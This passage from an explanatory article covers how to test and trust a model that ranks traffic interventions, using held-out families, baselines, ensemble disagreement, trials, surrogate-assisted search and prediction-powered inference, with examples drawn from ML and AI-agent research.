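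Holding out a random few of the 60 changes is a better test, but still too easy. If ten of the changes are mini-roundabouts and two of those are held out, the model has still trained on the other eight. The data will contain nothing similar to the town's first roundabout, so the analyst should hold out every mini-roundabout, train on the rest, and repeat this for each type of change.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a test like this for predicting AI models' benchmark scores. Accuracy was mostly lower for held-out families than in ordinary cross-validation. It also varied widely, with an R² of 0.32 for one family and 0.87 for another, so an average over families can hide very poor accuracy on one of them.

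A ranking can even reverse between families. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored layouts for robot warehouses by the predicted traffic at their busiest point. Layouts with a higher peak tended to break down in more simulations if they were derived from a common human design (correlation 0.39), but in fewer if they were derived from a regular lattice (−0.25). The traffic predictions were accurate in both families, but the lattice offered so many alternative routes that the busiest point no longer limited the whole warehouse.

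Separate families can also share a feature that reveals the label. In the dataset that *KinyaMed* (2026) describes, no family appeared in both training and test data, but all 114,321 test rows reused a phrase from training, and the phrases determined the labels. The council would have this problem if one junction received a turning lane in 2015 and a mini-roundabout in 2021, and one change was in the training data and the other in the test data. *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts whether AI agents will complete their tasks, handles such overlaps by dropping every training run that used the same underlying model as the agent being tested. In a separate test, it drops every training run that used the same surrounding software.

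The last step is to hold out the changes least like the rest, as Mao and colleagues did with genes, and see how the errors grow. For materials, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) sets up tests that leave out one chemical element, or a whole row or column of the periodic table. The council's analyst could take each pair of held-out changes, note how far the less familiar one is from the training data, and record whether the model ordered the pair correctly. The results below are invented.

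| Distance of the less familiar change | Pairs | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 120 | 12% |
| 1 to 2 | 90 | 21% |
| 2 to 3 | 40 | 43% |

If the full roundabout is at a distance of 2.5, the model ranks it against other changes little better than chance. If it is at 4, the test provides no evidence of how well the model ranks it. The percentages are also less certain than the number of pairs suggests, because the same change appears in many pairs.

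### Compare the model with cheaper methods

A low regret may only mean that the candidates were all similar, so the analyst should calculate the regret of a random choice on the same lists. A stronger baseline is to always choose the intervention that did best on average in the training data. If that was a turning lane, the baseline is to build one everywhere. The analyst has to pick this intervention without looking at the test results, or the baseline gets an unfair advantage.

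The nearest-neighbour method from the AI experiments is a third baseline, and a model that only ties with it is no better than a lookup table. The mean effect of all past changes can't rank candidates, but it is worth including because a model that estimates effect sizes less accurately than this mean can't be relied on to tell whether a candidate beats doing nothing.

Small leads over these alternatives are often due to chance. Suppose the model's choices save an average of 9 seconds per driver across 20 held-out junctions, while adding a turning lane at every junction saves 7. If the difference has a standard deviation of 6 seconds across junctions, the average lead of 2 seconds has a standard error of 6/√20, or about 1.3 seconds. A lead that size could easily disappear at another 20 junctions.

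### Warning signs on a single candidate

A model that passes these tests can still be wrong about a particular layout. A prediction far from the training data isn't necessarily a bad one, though. *Exactness at Inference* gives the example of the function sin(x² + y²), with training points near the origin and test points further out. Because the function repeats, anyone who has worked out the formula can use the training data to get the answer at 56% of the test points. Those points were on average *further* from the training data than the others (1.16 against 0.82), so a rule that rejected the most distant points first would have tended to reject the answerable ones.

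Predictions can also be unreliable for inputs close to the training data. Lawal and colleagues trained models on readings from a roadside air sensor up to the end of November, then tested them on the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range, but the relation between the readings and the pollution had changed, which no check on the inputs alone could have detected. One method's 95% intervals contained only 69% to 74% of the true values each month from December to March. Another novelty check trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that such networks sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs well too.

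Disagreement between separately trained models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models all overestimate a roundabout by about 20 seconds, and their individual errors differ by about 2. Their predictions then differ by only about 2 seconds, which doesn't reveal the shared 20-second error. That error cancels if the models make it about every candidate, but if they make it only about the roundabout, all five can rank the wrong option first.

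This happened outside the training data in a test in *Exactness at Inference*, where several networks learned a function that falls with the square of the distance from a point. Beyond the training range, their disagreement was only 9% of their error, because they all continued in similar straight lines. Lawal and colleagues had more encouraging results. In the new regimes, an ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across datasets. But the 95% intervals contained only 60% of the true values, so the spread was a better guide to which predictions to check first than to how wrong they might be.

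Language models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more similar.

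However, agreement between models predicted their performance well in *ODP-Bench* (2025), with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on two image collections unlike their training data. That test concerned average performance over a whole collection, where luck on single images cancels out. A council judging one roundabout has no such average. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) sensibly suggests treating agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct, and disagreement as a strong reason to investigate. Agreement is more informative between models with different assumptions, such as a neural network and a theory of when drivers pull out.

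The analyst can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as mirroring the map or moving the roundabout by ten centimetres. If some candidates change places in the ranking, the gaps between them are too small for the model to resolve. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares two such checks on a small language model answering multiple-choice questions. The first check, which compared the model's answers with those of a lower-precision copy, gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the model's own uncertainty. The second check, which changed the order of the answer options, helped more.

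Stability alone is weak evidence, because a model that ignores the layout completely would also be stable. A stricter test is to check what the model predicts for an edit that should have no effect. If it predicts that renaming the street will save 6 seconds per driver, then a predicted saving of 6 seconds for a turning lane is no evidence that the lane would help.

The analyst can test all these signals on the held-out changes. If the changes with the most disagreement were no more likely than the others to be in the wrong order, the analyst should stop using disagreement as a warning.

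### Try the best few

A ranking that is too unreliable for making the final choice may still be good enough for choosing which interventions to try. Suppose the council can temporarily set up any of 16 layouts with cones and portable signals. As in the earlier example with 16 candidates, the layouts' true savings average zero with a standard deviation of 10 seconds per driver, and the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with those savings.

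To plan the trials, the council needs to know how many days it takes to tell two layouts apart. If σ is the standard deviation of a single day's result and d is the true difference, the number of days for each layout is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d² ≈ 15.7σ²/d².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With σ = 10 seconds, detecting a difference of 10 seconds takes 16 days per layout, 5 seconds takes 63, and 2 seconds takes 393. The council can ignore the last case, since choosing the worse of two layouts that are 2 seconds apart loses only 2 seconds. The formula assumes independent days, so a trial that includes a wet fortnight or a school holiday would need to be longer.

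Suppose each trial costs £5,000 to set up and £500 a day to run, so a 16-day trial costs £13,000. The table shows the savings if the trials identify the best layout among those tried. Allowing for noise in the trials would lower these savings by about half a second or less.

| Approach | Cost of trials | Expected saving per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Build the top-ranked layout untested | £0 | 12.5 seconds |
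| Try 3 random layouts, build the best | £39,000 | 8.5 seconds |
| Try the 3 highest-ranked, build the best | £39,000 | 16.2 seconds |
| Try all 16, build the best | £208,000 | 17.7 seconds |

Suppose 10,000 drivers use the junction every day and the council values their time at £10 an hour. Trying the top three options, instead of building the first choice untested, would pay for itself in about a year. Trying the other 13 as well would take more than ten years to pay off.

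Trials matter more when the model is poor. With a correlation of only 0.3, the top-ranked layout would save 5.3 seconds, but the best of the top three would save about 12.

The council should also compare the unchanged junction with itself over different weeks, to see how large a difference arises by chance. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of changes to AI agents, includes repeat runs of unchanged agents and distinguishes gains larger than the noise between runs from other observed gains.

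Changes that are quick to reverse allow a more efficient design. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions such as having a reviewer check an AI agent's next step. It randomized whether to intervene at each possible point, so a single run provided several comparisons. The effects varied substantially with what the agent was doing. A council could similarly switch between two signal timings at random every few hours, though a queue left by one timing would affect the next period's result. Neither design shows how drivers behave after a year of practice.

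### Predict, test and retrain

Trial results can also improve the model before it chooses what to try next. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, which introduced a method called DSAGE in 2022, does this with game levels:

1. Simulate an agent in some random levels and train a model to predict how it does.
2. Search a large number of new levels using only the model's predictions.
3. Simulate the agent in a selection of the levels that the search found.
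4. Add the results to the training data, retrain the model, and return to step 2.

The aim of DSAGE was to build a large collection of playable levels in which the agent behaved in varied ways. In a maze game, DSAGE needed about 33,900 simulations to reach a standard that took 100,000 without a model. In a version of Mario, it needed about 2,500 instead of 5,800.

The gain depended on testing small batches. A basic version of DSAGE simulated every level the search proposed, so in the maze game it retrained the model only six or seven times, compared with about 220 for the full method. It also lacked a step that first predicts where the agent will go. In Mario, this version needed 10,000 simulations, more than the search needed without a model. Another experiment showed that most of the benefit of small batches came from repeatedly correcting the model's errors. The search finds levels that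 the model overestimates, so simulating those levels provides the data the model lacks.

Researchers have applied this idea to warehouse design. *Layout Design for Intelligent Warehouse by Evolution with Fitness Approximation* (2018) used a neural network to predict results for most layouts and simulated only a small fraction. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) extended DSAGE to warehouses with up to 200 robots, where one evaluation could take ten minutes. In the largest warehouse, the standard human design became congested in every test run, while the DSAGE layout never did. The layout from a search without a learned model did almost as well, with 6.27 completed tasks per time step compared with 6.30 for DSAGE. In the most crowded warehouse, the DSAGE layout avoided congestion in only 30% of runs, compared with 80%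 for the layout from the search without a model.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2025) combines a learned "environment critic" with a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, to produce warehouse layouts. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, using a model trained on the agent's logs.

A formula can still outperform a learned model with far less computation. Luo and colleagues' method uses a formula to rearrange shelves so as to lower the predicted peak in traffic and shorten trips. Its layouts beat those from DSAGE at every pattern of demand in their main comparison. It took 19 minutes on one processor core and no simulations, while DSAGE took 25,000 simulations and about 19 hours on 64 cores. The formula works because its assumption about bottlenecks suits ordinary warehouses. It would be a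 poor guide for lattice layouts, as the reversed correlation showed.

### Correct the predictions with a few real results

Once the council has tried a layout for a few days, it can combine those results with the model's predictions for many other days. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without carrying over the model's bias. In the notation of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

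θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(W<sub>j</sub>) + (1/L) Σ (Z<sub>j</sub> − λg(W<sub>j</sub>)).

The first sum covers U days that have only a prediction g(W<sub>j</sub>), based on known conditions W<sub>j</sub> such as traffic volume. The second covers L days that also have a real result Z<sub>j</sub>. The number λ sets the weight of the predictions.

Suppose λ is 1, and the model predicts that a turning lane will save an average of 25 seconds over 1,000 ordinary days. On 16 trial days, it predicted a saving of 22 seconds, but the real saving was 12. The model was 10 seconds too high on those days, so the estimate is 25 − 10 = 15 seconds. Any constant error in the model shifts both predictions by the same amount, so it cancels. The trial alone would have given 12 seconds, which is too low if the trial days were quieter than usual.

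The benefit depends on how well the model predicts differences between days. If predictions and results correlate at ρ across days, and predicted days far outnumber trial days, the best λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of the trial average alone. With ρ = 0.7, 16 trial days give about the same precision as 31 without predictions. If the predictions are uncorrelated with the results, there is no gain, and the sample sizes in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to the classical ones.

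The trial days and the other days must come from the same population, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. The council can't use trials held only on Sundays to correct predictions for Fridays. It also can't subtract the average error for its three shortlisted layouts from the predictions for the other 13, because the model probably overestimated those three by more than the rest, due to the optimiser's curse.

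*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) adapts the method to randomised experiments in which researchers observe only some participants but have predictions for all of them. The resulting estimates of the average effect stay unbiased, and the paper's software helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. *PERRY* (2025) explains that policies that make many decisions in a row need a different version, because the model has to generate the episodes as well as predict their returns.

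### When to abstain

A council has the strongest reason to ignore a ranking when it can't undo the change, can't try it first, and would lose a lot if the model were wrong. A full roundabout that requires demolishing houses meets all three conditions. The reason is weaker for retimed lights, even if every warning sign is present, because an engineer can restore the old timings the same evening.

The council can calculate the value of being able to reverse a change. Suppose a roundabout has a 60% chance of saving 25 seconds per driver and a 40% chance of adding 10. Building it permanently saves 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 10 = 11 seconds on average. If the council could remove it whenever it failed, the average saving would be 0.6 × 25 = 15 seconds, ignoring the cost of removal. A cheap trial is therefore worth up to 4 seconds per driver. Without a trial, the average still favours building, but it is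 a poor basis for a decision if the bad outcome includes fatal crashes.

An automatic rule can determine when to abstain, but such rules also make mistakes. Lawal and colleagues tested a method that declines to answer when it has too little information about a case. It declined 98% of the time on the five datasets where the test went beyond the training range. On one of these, a dataset on concrete strength, it answered 3% of cases, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those.

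If the council ignores the model to avoid extrapolating, it still has to guess about the same unfamiliar future, whether it leaves the queues as they are or builds whatever an engineer or a councillor prefers. Lawal and colleagues similarly write that abstention "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty". They recommend deciding beforehand what to do when a model abstains, such as ordering a human review, adding a safety margin or taking a new measurement.

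The council can test whether its fallback, the engineers' judgment, is better than the model by asking the engineers to rank the same held-out changes without seeing the results, then comparing their regret with the model's. If the engineers do worse even on the least familiar changes, giving them the decision when the model is extrapolating would lead to a worse choice. The engineers may still know things about this junction that no description includes, so the fairest comparison lets them see the model's ranking and change it.
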